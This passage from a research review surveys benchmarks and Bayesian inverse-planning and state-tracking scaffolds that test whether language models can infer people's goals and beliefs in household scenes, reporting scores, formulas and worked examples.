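The older models were barely better than chance at distinguishing help from hindrance. Shi and colleagues found that the models often confused deliberate hindering with attempts to help that failed because of a false belief. Some of the models' errors came from misreading the video, since objects in a person's hand can be small or hidden. But when Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o an accurate list of the actions, its overall score rose only to 53.2%, so vision wasn't its main problem.

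This confusion may not be constraint neglect. An observer who overlooks an adviser's ignorance should see too much ill will, because bad advice looks deliberate when the adviser seems to know the truth. Shi and colleagues instead report that the models had particular trouble when someone was trying to hinder, and that most could infer beliefs if the question assumed an intention to help. That looks more like the charity that Wu and Shi found in models' judgments of Dr Bauer, who reported his colleague. Separate scores for honest mistakes and deliberate deception would show which error is more common.

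GPT-5.4 has closed most of the gap on questions about helping and hindering, answering 84.7% correctly, but it got only 49.7% of the goal questions in *MMToM-QA* right. Its weakness is clearly more specific than a general inability to infer what people are trying to do, and it likely shows up in the empty-handed questions.

Small differences between models in this table mean little, because scores also depend on how researchers run the test. GPT-4o scored 50.6% overall in Shi and colleagues' paper, 63.6% in Liao and colleagues' paper, and 41.8% in Yi and colleagues' paper, which used chain of thought. Differences in how researchers gave the model the video may account for much of this variation.

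### What the father couldn't see

Both household tests are multiple choice, so a model never has to say in its own words why someone acted. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions instead. Its 591 illustrated stories are modelled on a booklet of tasks that psychologists use with children. Most of the stories aren't about constraints, but one of the booklet's tasks is a good example of constraint neglect.

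Marie's mother has left three cookies in the kitchen, and the large one is on a shelf. From where he stands, Marie's father can see only the small and medium cookies. Marie asks him to pack "the big cookie" for her snack. He should pack the medium one, because it is the biggest he can see. Most of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the large one.

The researchers then told the models that the father had packed the medium cookie and asked why. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested, for example, that the large cookie might be too big for a snack. Such explanations assume he rejected the large cookie, but he didn't know it was there. This is a very simple case of constraint neglect, since his choice is evidence of what he could see, not of what he thinks makes a good snack.

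The models may not have noticed the constraint, because only the picture shows what the father can see. The scores for *CoMMET*'s stories about intentions suggest that pictures are a large part of the difficulty. When a story required information from a picture, the models got 9.8% to 29.3% right, and people got 40.0%. On stories told entirely in text, Claude Opus 4.7 got 90.5% right, GPT-5.4 got 76.2%, and people got 66.7%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different stories.

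The cookie task would be more informative with a second version that described the father's view in words. If the models still said that the large cookie was too big for a snack, they would be failing to use the constraint, but if they said that he couldn't see it, their original mistake would have come from the picture.

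## Adding inverse planning to a language model

When someone leaves a container empty-handed, GPT-4 almost always names the wrong goal. It may still be able to do the easier task of predicting what a person who wanted a plate would do next. Inverse planning needs only such predictions, because Bayes' rule can turn them into a judgment about the goal. Jin and colleagues built a scaffold on this principle and published it alongside *MMToM-QA*. Several later systems use the same principle but change how they describe the scene, where the likelihoods come from, or what counts as evidence.

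### How BIP-ALM works

Jin and colleagues call their scaffold BIP-ALM, for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. It first combines the video and the text into a record of the apartment's state, s, and the person's action, a, at every step. A program builds a three-dimensional map from each video frame and works out which objects are inside or close to which others. The simulator supplied the objects' outlines and the person's pose, which made this step easier than it would be with footage of a real kitchen. GPT-4 translates the text into statements such as In(apple, fridge) and actions such as "walk towards kitchen". Where the video and text disagree, the program keeps the text, because the facts it extracts from video are more likely to be wrong.

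GPT-4 also turns the two possible answers into hypotheses. Each consists of a goal g, such as getting a plate, and a belief b about where the object might be.

The program treats the person as an agent who wants an object but knows only part of what is in the apartment. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. At the start, the person thinks the object could be anywhere. Each look into a container either reveals the object or rules that place out. The person then acts sensibly given the goal and the places not yet ruled out, even if the object is really somewhere else.

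The posterior for a goal and a current belief is

P(g, b_t | s, a) ∝ P(g) × P(b_0) × Π π(a_τ | g, b_τ) P(b_τ | b_τ−1, s_τ)

where the product runs over every step τ up to the present, t. The factor π is the likelihood of the action for someone with that goal and belief. The factor after it is the probability that the person's belief would have changed in that way, given what they could see. Because π depends on what the person believes, the formula can allow for ignorance.

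With only two answers, the program just has to compare them. It treats the two goals as equally likely at the start, so the priors cancel and leave a ratio:

P(H1 | s, a) / P(H2 | s, a) = [π(a_t | g1, b1) P(b1 | b̂, s_t)] / [π(a_t | g2, b2) P(b2 | b̂, s_t)] × Π [π(a_τ | g1, b̂_τ) / π(a_τ | g2, b̂_τ)]

The first fraction covers the latest step, and the product covers the earlier ones. The symbol b̂ stands for the program's estimate of what the person believed at an earlier step.

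Suppose someone opens a cabinet that holds chips and closes it without taking anything. Closing it has a likelihood of 0.05 if they wanted chips and 0.9 if they wanted a plate, a ratio of 18 to 1 in favour of the plate. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that they wanted a plate is about 0.95. Opening the cabinet should not affect the ratio, because the person couldn't yet see inside.

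The ratios BIP-ALM actually produces can be much weaker. For Karen, who opened an oven containing a plate and closed it again, Jin and colleagues report a ratio of 1.32 in favour of the salmon over the plate, a posterior of only 0.57. They explain that opening the oven counted in favour of the plate and closing it counted against. But Karen couldn't have known about the plate before she opened the oven. The prompt that produces the likelihoods lists the true state of the apartment next to her belief, so the language model may have used information she didn't have. If so, BIP-ALM failed to account for a constraint, the limit on her knowledge, when it calculated the likelihood of her opening the oven, and the evidence from her closing it was just strong enough to make up for the error.

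A ratio of 1.32 scores the same as a ratio of 18 on a two-choice question. BIP-ALM's accuracy therefore measures how often it favors the correct answer, but not whether it is as confident as it should be.

### Why a small model can supply the likelihoods

Older inverse-planning programs get their likelihoods from a planner that computes what a sensible person would do under every possible goal and belief. This computation is slow in an apartment with about 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects. Jin and colleagues replaced the planner with a language model. Their program gives the model a goal, the state of the apartment and the places the person still considers possible, then reads the probability the model assigns to the action the person took.

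Jin and colleagues used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and LLaMA 2, with 7 billion. Models this small are poor at answering the questions directly, but predicting one action for a person with a stated goal and belief is a much narrower task. The vocabulary is small and fixed, and the program handles everything else, including updating the person's belief and comparing goals. The simulator also provides plenty of correct examples. They tuned each model on 20,000 examples from 1,000 videos, which took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The examples contained no test questions.

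The table gives the percentage of correct answers to each type of goal question, with both video and text.

| Type of goal question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM, untuned LLaMA 2 | BIP-ALM, tuned LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the right place | 90.0 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| False belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 48.0 | 77.3 |
| Leaves a container empty-handed | 83.3 | 4.0 | 29.3 | 72.0 |
| Future actions | 88.9 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 80.0 |
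| All goal questions | 88.5 | 34.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 |

BIP-ALM more than doubled GPT-4V's score with a far smaller model. Most of the gain came from the false-belief and empty-handed questions, and tuning was essential for both types. Without tuning, BIP-ALM still chose the wrong goal in most of the empty-handed scenes.

A larger model doesn't solve this problem. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, ran the same kind of inverse planning with untuned Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models got 22.7%, 16.0% and 21.3% of the empty-handed questions right, respectively.

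These scores show that Bayes' rule carries any mistake in the likelihoods into the result. An invented example shows how a correct formula can reproduce GPT-4's error. Suppose a model's input shows the plate in the oven, and the model gives opening the oven a likelihood of 0.6 for someone who wants the plate and 0.3 for someone who wants the salmon. Suppose it then gives closing the oven likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.9, on the assumption that people usually close an oven after opening it. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.48 for the plate and 0.27 for the salmon, which favours the plate by about 1.8 to 1.

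The models may have learned habits specific to simulated people during tuning, since the same planner generated the behaviour in the training videos and the test. To check this, Jin and colleagues had three people control the figure in two new apartments and wrote 60 goal questions about what they did. BIP-ALM got 68.3% right with LLaMA 2 and 75.0% with GPT-J, compared with 45.0% for GPT-4V. The models' likelihood estimates seem to have carried over to real people's choices, at least in similar homes. A locked cupboard would be a harder test, because the models had no examples of one to learn from.

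Familiarity with the simulator alone does little to improve goal inference. Jin and colleagues also tuned Video-LLaMA 2, a model that takes video as input, to describe scenes and actions from the training videos. Its score on the goal questions rose only from 38.3% to 43.7%.

### Good likelihoods from an untuned model

LAIP, the scaffold from the restaurant stories, gets its likelihoods from a large model without tuning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* reports that LAIP with GPT-4, given only the text, answered 67.5% of the household goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people who had only the text.

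LAIP scored 80.4% on the empty-handed questions, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4 alone and 65.0% for people. So GPT-4 could predict that someone who wanted chips would take them, even though it inferred the wrong goal when asked directly. LAIP also shows that usable likelihoods don't require tuning. It has the model reason about what a person with each goal would do before showing it what the person did, which may be why it succeeded where the untuned Llama models failed.

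On the false-belief questions, though, LAIP scored only 46.6%, barely above GPT-4's 42.7% and slightly worse than guessing. People scored 76.7%, and BIP-ALM with GPT-J scored 68.0%. LAIP therefore corrected how GPT-4 handles options that a person passed over, but hardly improved how it handles a person's ignorance, the one constraint that these goal questions test.

Gelpí and colleagues don't explain the low score. One possible reason is that Mark's false belief appears only as a premise in the question, while the description of the apartment puts a water glass in the cabinet. A model that predicts Mark's actions from the description will predict that he walks to that cabinet if he wants the glass. Before computing the likelihood, by contrast, BIP-ALM removes the cabinet from the list of places where Mark thinks the glass could be.

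### Ordinary language and a second person

BIP-ALM works with one person and a fixed set of symbols. When Shi and colleagues ran it on *MuMA-ToM*, their test about two people who help or hinder each other, it scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Their own system, LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), describes everything in ordinary sentences, so it can use any language model without tuning.

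Each of LIMP's hypotheses, H, covers three things about a person: where they think objects are, whether they mean to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. GPT-4o writes one hypothesis for each possible answer. It then estimates how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be if that hypothesis were true:

P(H | events) ∝ P(H) × Π π(action_t | history, H) × Π π(remark_t | history, H)

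Suppose a woman has just put a potato in the fridge, and she tells a housemate who is looking for a potato that there is one in the fridge. She is likely to say this if she wants to help the housemate and unlikely to say it if she wants to hinder them.

LIMP answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o alone and 93.5% for people. Without the inverse-planning step, it scored 55.3%. Shi and colleagues argue that language models are better at producing behaviour from a given state of mind than at inferring a state of mind from behaviour. For example, GPT-4o can readily write the lie that a hostile housemate would tell, but it has trouble recognising such a lie.

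LIMP did nearly as well as people on questions about where someone thinks an object is (93.4%), but much worse on whether someone is helping or hindering (67.7%). Some of its errors start with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which converts the video into a list of actions. When Gemini doesn't identify what a person picked up, GPT-4o infers the missing object from the text, which raised the accuracy of the recognised actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. But this step can't remove an action that Gemini added by mistake. In Shi and colleagues' example, a person opens and closes a fridge, and Gemini's list wrongly includes taking something out. That kind of error would reverse the evidence in a scene where the person takes nothing.

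### Choosing what to model

In BIP-ALM and LIMP, researchers decided in advance which mental states to include. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model make that decision for each question. (A different Zhang leads the team behind *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity*.)

AutoToM first has GPT-4o list what happened in the story, step by step. It then proposes the smallest model that might answer the question, using only the last step. GPT-4o suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as what the person saw or believed, and estimates all the probabilities that link them. AutoToM discards the least likely values and calculates the posterior. To decide whether the result is good enough, it computes a utility:

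U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

Here H is the entropy of the posterior, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. If U is below −0.693, AutoToM adds the variable that raises U the most. When no other variable raises U, it goes back one step in the story and tries again.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are still fresh. AutoToM's first model includes only what she saw and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks they are fresh, so U is −0.733. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97. U rises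 to −0.195, and the search stops.

AutoToM's threshold for stopping is quite low. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, it stops as soon as one answer reaches a probability of about 67%. It could therefore settle on a goal without considering an earlier step in which the person passed over the object. Stopping early made little difference on *MMToM-QA*. AutoToM got 75.5% of all questions right, and a version that always used every step got 76.5% with about four times as much computation.

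With GPT-4o, AutoToM scored 62.3% on the goal questions, nearly twice the 32.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. Both used the same written record of the events, so the difference can't come from a better view of the video. A version with a fixed set of variables (goal, belief and observation) did somewhat better on the household questions overall, scoring 79.8%, but it scored only 50.8% on *MuMA-ToM*, where the full AutoToM scored 81.4%. The main benefit of choosing the variables automatically is that the same program works on many kinds of story.

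ThoughtTracing, another general method, doesn't specify a model of the variables. As Liao and colleagues describe it, a language model writes several hypotheses in plain language about what a person is thinking, carries them forward through the story, and reweights them according to what the person perceives and does. With GPT-4o and only the text, it answered 78.4% of the belief questions correctly but only 37.8% of the goal questions, so weighing hypotheses against actions isn't enough if the weights are wrong.

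### Letting a small model correct a large one

Small tuned models are trained on how people in the simulator behave, but they have less knowledge of the world than large ones. Tuning a very large model is expensive and, in Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, unreliable. When they tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 directly, it answered 29.3% of the empty-handed questions correctly, less than half the score of the tuned 8-billion version. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding good training settings for a large model.

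Their alternative, the scalable Bayesian planner, leaves the large model as it is and corrects its likelihoods with two copies of a small model, one tuned and one untuned:

π(a) = (1/Z) × π_large(a) × π_tuned(a) / π_untuned(a)

The fraction shows how tuning changed the probability the small model gives an action, and the formula applies the same change to the large model's probability. Z rescales the results so they add up to one.

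Suppose a person who wants chips has just opened a cabinet that contains some, and the large model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to taking the chips and closing the door. Tuning lowers the small model's probability for closing the door from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises its probability for taking the chips from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these relative changes gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125 for closing the door and 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 for taking the chips. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, closing the door has a likelihood of 0.14 instead of 0.5. Closing the door is therefore much stronger evidence that the person doesn't want chips.

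Llama 3.1 405B got 76.9% of the goal questions right with an 8-billion-parameter guide, compared with 60.0% without it. With the guide, it got about 76% of the empty-handed questions right. Guides with 4 billion parameters worked almost as well when Zhang and colleagues used them with the 70-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the stories to five new settings, such as a medieval castle, ancient Egypt and outer space. Without any new tuning, the guided 405-billion-parameter model still got 75% to 76% of the goal questions right. The guide must have learned something about searching for objects that doesn't depend on the setting being a modern apartment.

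### Limiting evidence to what a person could know

A language model that supplies likelihoods is usually given the whole story, including events the person never saw. BIP-ALM's treatment of Karen's oven suggests how such information can leak into the calculation. Liao and colleagues designed PIP-ToM to prevent this.

PIP-ToM keeps a separate store for each character, containing only what that character saw, did, said or heard. It also records the source of each item. If Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the cabinet, PIP-ToM records in his store that she said so, not that the magazine is there. It then checks how the items bear on each possible answer. An unsuccessful search of a location is evidence against it, while the fact that nobody opened a cabinet isn't evidence for or against it.

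The system builds on an existing inverse-planning model and adjusts its likelihoods, L, with a factor Φ:

L_new = min(1, L × Φ)

Φ is above 1 for evidence that supports a hypothesis, below 1 for evidence that contradicts it, and exactly 1 when the evidence is missing or irrelevant. Liao and colleagues present these factors as heuristic adjustments, not estimated probabilities, so the final scores rank the answers but aren't necessarily posteriors in the strict sense.

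With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM got 90.3% of the goal questions right, slightly more than people's 88.5%. It also raised the small model Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the empty-handed questions from 1.3% to 85.3%. The GPT-4o version's score on goal questions fell to 76.0% without the separate stores and to 70.5% without the step that relates evidence to answers.

Liao and colleagues tested the stores more directly with 50 stories, each in two versions. In both versions, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places. The character sees the move in one version and misses it in the other. When the character missed the move, PIP-ToM correctly identified where they thought the object was 99% of the time. Without the stores, its accuracy was only 22%, and every wrong answer was the object's new location. With or without the stores, PIP-ToM always identified the object's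 actual location correctly.

This is good evidence that separate stores make a system allow for ignorance when it infers beliefs. The results for goals are harder to interpret. PIP-ToM uses adapters written for particular tasks, and its rules specify which kinds of evidence are relevant to which kinds of claim. Part of its success on the household questions may come from these rules, which could work less well on stories their designers didn't anticipate.

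### Comparing the scores

The table lists the percentages of correct answers on *MMToM-QA*. LIMP is missing because its main results are for *MuMA-ToM*, which has different questions. MindZero, the training method tested on grids with coloured blocks, is also missing.

| Input | System | Underlying model | Reported by | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | People | – | Jin and colleagues | 91.0 | 74.0 |
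| Text only | Bare model | GPT-4 | Jin and colleagues | 62.0 | 34.0 |
| Text only | Bare model | o3-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 64.3 | 46.8 |
| Text only | Bare model | DeepSeek R1 | Zhang and colleagues | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| Text only | ThoughtTracing | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 78.4 | 37.8 |
| Text only | BIP-ALM | LLaMA 2 7B, tuned | Jin and colleagues | 82.3 | 58.7 |
| Text only | LAIP | GPT-4 | Gelpí and colleagues | – | 67.5 |
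| Text only | Scalable Bayesian planner | Llama 3.1 405B, guided | Zhang and colleagues | 82.7 | 72.9 |
| Video and text | People | – | Jin and colleagues | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| Video and text | Bare model | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| Video and text | Bare model | GPT-5.4 | Liao and colleagues | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| Video and text | BIP-ALM | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 64.3 | 48.0 |
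| Video and text | BIP-ALM | LLaMA 2 7B, tuned | Jin and colleagues | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| Video and text | AutoToM | GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 88.7 | 62.3 |
| Video and text | AutoToM | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| Video and text | Scalable Bayesian planner | Llama 3.1 405B, guided | Zhang and colleagues | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| Video and text | PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 99.7 | 90.3 |
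| Video and text | PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | Liao and colleagues | 99.7 | 91.3 |

The input differs among the "video and text" rows. AutoToM and PIP-ToM read a written record that another program had compiled from both sources, while BIP-ALM extracted its own facts with help from the simulator.

Jin and colleagues report an overall score of 76.7% for BIP-ALM using LLaMA 2 after tuning, while Liao and colleagues' table lists 56.2% using GPT-4o. Jin and colleagues' own untuned versions scored 59.7% with LLaMA 2 and 65.3% with GPT-J, so 56.2% is close to what one would expect without tuning. Both figures may well be accurate, but the lower one shouldn't count as evidence that BIP-ALM failed to replicate, because they describe different systems.

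The two results for AutoToM are harder to reconcile, because both reportedly used GPT-4o as the underlying model. Liao and colleagues' figures for AutoToM on *MuMA-ToM* match the original figures exactly, so only the household test results differ. They also list a lower cost per question on the household test, which suggests a different version or configuration of AutoToM.

On their own, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 are a fairer baseline than GPT-4 because both reason at length before answering. R1 got 45.0% of the empty-handed questions right and o3-mini got 38.7%. Both did better than GPT-4, which got nearly all of them wrong, but no better than guessing. Every inverse-planning system in the table with tuned or guided likelihoods beat them on goals.

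PIP-ToM also helps a large, recent model, GPT-5.4. The model already inferred beliefs well on its own, but PIP-ToM raised its score on goals by more than 40 percentage points.

### Costs and remaining failures

These systems use the language model to make many small predictions instead of giving one answer. On the household questions, AutoToM made an average of 31 calls to GPT-4o and used about 14,400 tokens per question. The version that always considered every step made 117 calls and used about 57,200 tokens. PIP-ToM used about 7,000 tokens per household question with GPT-4o, but 19,000 on *MuMA-ToM*, where it also must interpret conversations.

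BIP-ALM's small models take little compute to run, but someone has to tune them and design the symbols. The scalable planner needs a very large model and two small ones running at the same time. A smaller model may be able to replace the very large one, since the newer Llama 3.3 70B with a guide scored 77.8% on goals, slightly more than the 405-billion-parameter model. MindZero moves the extra computation into training, so the trained model needs no planner when it answers.

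Inverse planning can choose only among the hypotheses it is given. *MMToM-QA* supplies two answers, but an assistant in a real home would have to think of the possible goals itself. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoToM sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, particularly when a mental state is hard to define, and that it can miss a relevant variable. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may suggest stereotyped explanations of what someone wants. If all the hypotheses are stereotypes, Bayes' rule will still make one of them look well supported.

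Even with good hypotheses, the likelihoods can be wrong. AutoToM's estimates become inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, and Jin and colleagues report that BIP-ALM's language models sometimes fail to predict a sensible plan. BIP-ALM also describes a scene only by what is inside or near what, which leaves out the direction a person is facing and the path ahead of them. Questions about future actions depend on both. PIP-ToM also did comparatively badly on these questions with every model that Liao and colleagues tried.

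## Whether the gains come from inverse planning or from tracking the scene

Most systems that improve goal inference first turn the story or video into an orderly record of events, then apply inverse planning to that record. Either step could account for the higher scores. If a good record is enough, language models on their own may do badly because they lose track of who has seen what, and their low scores are weak evidence that they can't infer goals.

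Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PDDL-MIND*, argue that poor state tracking is the main problem and that the models' reasoning is mostly sound. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, they add that stories in tests like *MMToM-QA* consist of a few types of event that change a small, closed world, so a test meant to measure theory of mind may mainly measure state tracking. Their evidence comes from a scaffold that tracks the state of that world but does no inverse planning.

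### How PDDL-MIND keeps the record

PDDL-MIND uses the same planning notation as LIRAS, the system for animated mazes. LIRAS has a language model write the rules for each scene, whereas PDDL-MIND uses one fixed file that the researchers wrote. The file covers people, places, objects and spoken messages, and it defines seven actions: moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. For example, to open a cabinet, a person must be where the cabinet is. Afterwards, the cabinet is open and the person has seen everything in it.

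A language model first translates the description of the apartment into a starting state in which nobody has seen any of the objects. It then translates the story into a list of actions, such as Karen opening the microwave in the kitchen. A program goes through the list, discards any action whose conditions don't hold, and applies the effects of the rest.

Finally, the language model uses the checked list to answer the question with chain of thought. After each action, the list shows everything the person has seen and heard so far. The method doesn't estimate likelihoods or apply Bayes' rule, and it needs only three model calls per question. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the checked lists and found that 36 fully matched their stories.

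The table gives the percentage of household questions each model answered correctly. The middle method, Discrete World Models, has the model divide the story into parts and describe the situation after each one, without fixed rules or a program to check it.

| Model | Goals, chain of thought | Goals, Discrete World Models | Goals, PDDL-MIND | Beliefs, chain of thought | Beliefs, PDDL-MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
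| Kimi K2 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 28.5 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o's score on goals nearly doubled with PDDL-MIND but fell by 15 points when the model had to keep its own record, so a record evidently helps only if it is reliable.

The gains were just as large on *MuMA-ToM*, the test with two people. On questions about whether someone is helping or hindering, where a person's ignorance often matters, GPT-4o rose from 31.1% to 92.0%. The starting score is uncertain, since Liao and colleagues measured unaided GPT-4o at 57.0%, but even from there the gain is 35 points. LIMP, which does use inverse planning, got 67.7% of these questions right with the same model.

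Over all the household questions, GPT-4o scored 61.4% with chain of thought, 77.4% with PDDL-MIND but no checking of the actions, and 88.3% with the full system. The 61.4% figure gives goal questions more weight than the 88.3% figure does. With equal weights, it would be 64.4%. Translating the story into a list of actions therefore added 13 to 16 points, and checking the list added another 11.

Yi and colleagues compare PDDL-MIND's 88.3% with the 82.5% scored by people who had only the text. This is the fairer comparison of methods because PDDL-MIND also reads only text, but people who saw the video as well scored 93.0%. The text-only readers also had to keep a description of about 1,600 tokens in mind, without a list of what the person described had seen. They might do better with PDDL-MIND's record in front of them.

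Adding inverse planning to a good record doesn't give a consistent advantage. PIP-ToM and AutoToM used identical records in Liao and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM got 90.3% of the household goal questions right and AutoToM got 69.3%, so PDDL-MIND's 85.7% lies between two systems that use inverse planning. These scores come from different papers, but they make it hard to argue that Bayes' rule matters most.

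### The errors that remain

Yi and colleagues examined 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with PDDL-MIND, 20 from each household test. In 13 cases, the record was wrong. One such record places David in a kitchen with a fridge, a microwave, a table and four cabinets, but lists only the stove among the things he has seen. In the other 27 cases, the record was correct but GPT-4o reasoned badly from it.

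This is consistent with the claim that tracking is the main problem, because the 40 cases come from the errors left after the record had removed most of them. PDDL-MIND's error rate with GPT-4o is about 12%. If two-thirds of those errors are failures of reasoning, a perfect record would still leave an error rate of about 8%. GPT-4o got more than a third of the household questions wrong when it worked from the story, so a perfect record would remove over three-quarters of its errors.

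That is strong evidence that the record helps, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o had lost track of the scene, because the record also puts a list of what the person has seen right before the question about what they want. In half of the goal questions, someone is heading for the right place or leaves a container empty-handed. The correct answer to these questions is an object the person hasn't seen yet, and the wrong answer is one they saw and left. A model can answer them by checking which of the two objects is missing from the list.

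A model that does this may have understood that people tend to take what they want when they find it, or it may have found a rule of thumb that happens to work. Either way, the list includes the passed-over option, which the bare model had to pick out for itself. Running PDDL-MIND with the same checked actions but without the lists of seen objects would show how much the lists matter.

A correct list isn't always enough to infer the right goal. In the scene where Karen looks in the fridge and the microwave and leaves the chips, GPT-4o had a correct list but still inferred that she wanted the chips. It rejected the other answer, a remote control, because nothing she did looked like a search for one.

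### Good at beliefs, bad at goals

If models mainly lost track of events, they should do badly on beliefs as well as goals, because both kinds of question are about the same searches. But GPT-5.4 got 98.0% of the belief questions right and 49.7% of the goal questions. It also got 87.0% on Hi-ToM, a set of questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, based on short stories in which objects move while people come and go.

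In 200 of the 300 belief questions, a person is about to open a container, and that last action is enough to give the answer, so these questions may require less tracking than they seem to. The other 100 ask about a container that the person passed earlier and never went back to check. GPT-5.4 made at most six mistakes on all the belief questions, so it got at least 94 of these 100 right and is unlikely to have lost track of the search.

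More reasoning had a similarly uneven effect on o3-mini. In scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint, its accuracy on beliefs rose from 71.6% at low effort to 97.1% at high effort, while its accuracy on goals rose only from 37.8% to 44.9%. The goal questions therefore depend mainly on something that the extra effort didn't improve.

Failure to track the scene also can't explain GPT-4's score of 2.7% on the empty-handed questions, because a model that didn't track what was in the cabinet would be right about half the time.

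### Why a record helped in kitchens but not on alien terrain

When Ying and colleagues removed the inference engine from LIRAS, a symbolic record hardly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of what the student and the astronaut wanted. Yi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, but several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

The household tests offer two answers, while Ying and colleagues compared ratings with people's. An observer who gives the better answer a probability of 0.6 every time gets full marks on a two-choice test, even if the evidence sometimes justifies 0.95. PDDL-MIND could therefore score well while weighing the evidence badly. But the rating scale can't be the whole explanation, because Ying and colleagues also used one for the mazes with keys and gems, and there the record did seem to help. Gemini's correlation with people was higher with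 the record in four of the five versions, and fell only when keys opened doors of a different colour. (The confidence intervals overlap in every case, so no single gain is certain.)

The models differ too. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a small, cheap model, and PDDL-MIND also did worse with Kimi K2, the weakest of its three models. The format of the record may matter as well, since PDDL-MIND's plain list leaves the model less to work out than LIRAS's planning code does.

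The most important difference is probably the kind of evidence in the scene. In a kitchen, the key evidence is an event, such as someone seeing the chips and leaving them, which a list can show directly. Inferring what the astronaut wants requires comparing the effort of each possible route, including the routes not taken. A record of what happened doesn't contain those comparisons, so they have to be calculated, as the inference engine in LIRAS does. PDDL-MIND's rules don't include distances or the effort an action takes, so its record couldn't show that getting coffee requires a ten-minute walk.

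On this view, a good record of the scene is enough when a constraint is a simple fact about it, but inverse planning is needed when the constraint is a drawback that an observer has to weigh. Nobody has tested this directly.

Inverse planning also depends on an accurate record of the scene. Ying and colleagues tried to run AutoToM on their animations by first having Gemini or GPT-4o describe them in words. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM's conclusions were unreliable.

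### Who decides what the right answer is

Both sides of this dispute measure success by the answer key of *MMToM-QA*, which comes from a program that Jin and colleagues call an ideal observer. The program has an exact record of what the simulated person has seen and access to the planner that controls the person. It simulates what the person would do under each possible combination of goal and belief, and rules out the hypotheses that don't match what the person did. Each question pairs a hypothesis that the program kept with one it ruled out.

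The answer key therefore assumes that a person searches sensibly for what they want. Inverse planners make the same assumption, which may explain part of their advantage. BIP-ALM has even more in common with the test, because its language models learned from the same planner's actions.

The key also doesn't account for how plausible a belief is. Karen can be looking for a remote control in the microwave if she believes there might be one there. A human observer might find that odd, but the ideal observer has no basis for treating it as unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants chips searches the fridge and then the microwave with probability 0.3, and someone who wants a remote control does so with probability 0.02. Suppose also that Karen leaves the chips with probability 0.05 if she wants them and 0.95 if she doesn't. The posterior for the chips is then 0.44. If the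 two search probabilities were equal, it would be 0.05.

So GPT-4o's answer about Karen counts as a failure of reasoning, but it was more sensible than it looks. Odd hiding places don't explain the poor scores in general, though, because GPT-4o was little better at inferring goals when researchers replaced the names of objects and places with letters.

The questions also treat the person as wanting one object or the other. Someone making lunch might want both a salmon and a plate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a person wants both, and that such a person leaves the plate in the oven with probability 0.6 while fetching the salmon first. The remaining 80% is divided equally between wanting only the plate and only the salmon. After the person leaves the plate, the probability that they want it is 0.27, compared with 0.05 if wanting both were impossible. The salmon is still the better answer,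 so the answer key is right, but an observer who assumed that people in a real kitchen want only one object would be too confident that this person doesn't want the plate.

PDDL-MIND has a similar advantage. In the simulator, a person sees everything in a room that isn't inside a closed container, and the rules file assumes much the same. Real people can open a cupboard and miss the chips behind the cereal. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may reflect a good fit between the rules and the tests rather than a general improvement in theory of mind.

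Jin and colleagues had five people answer each of 120 sampled questions. With the video and text available, the majority agreed with the answer key on every question. The ideal observer's standard therefore appears close to human judgment, at least for scenes like these.

### Three real people in two new apartments

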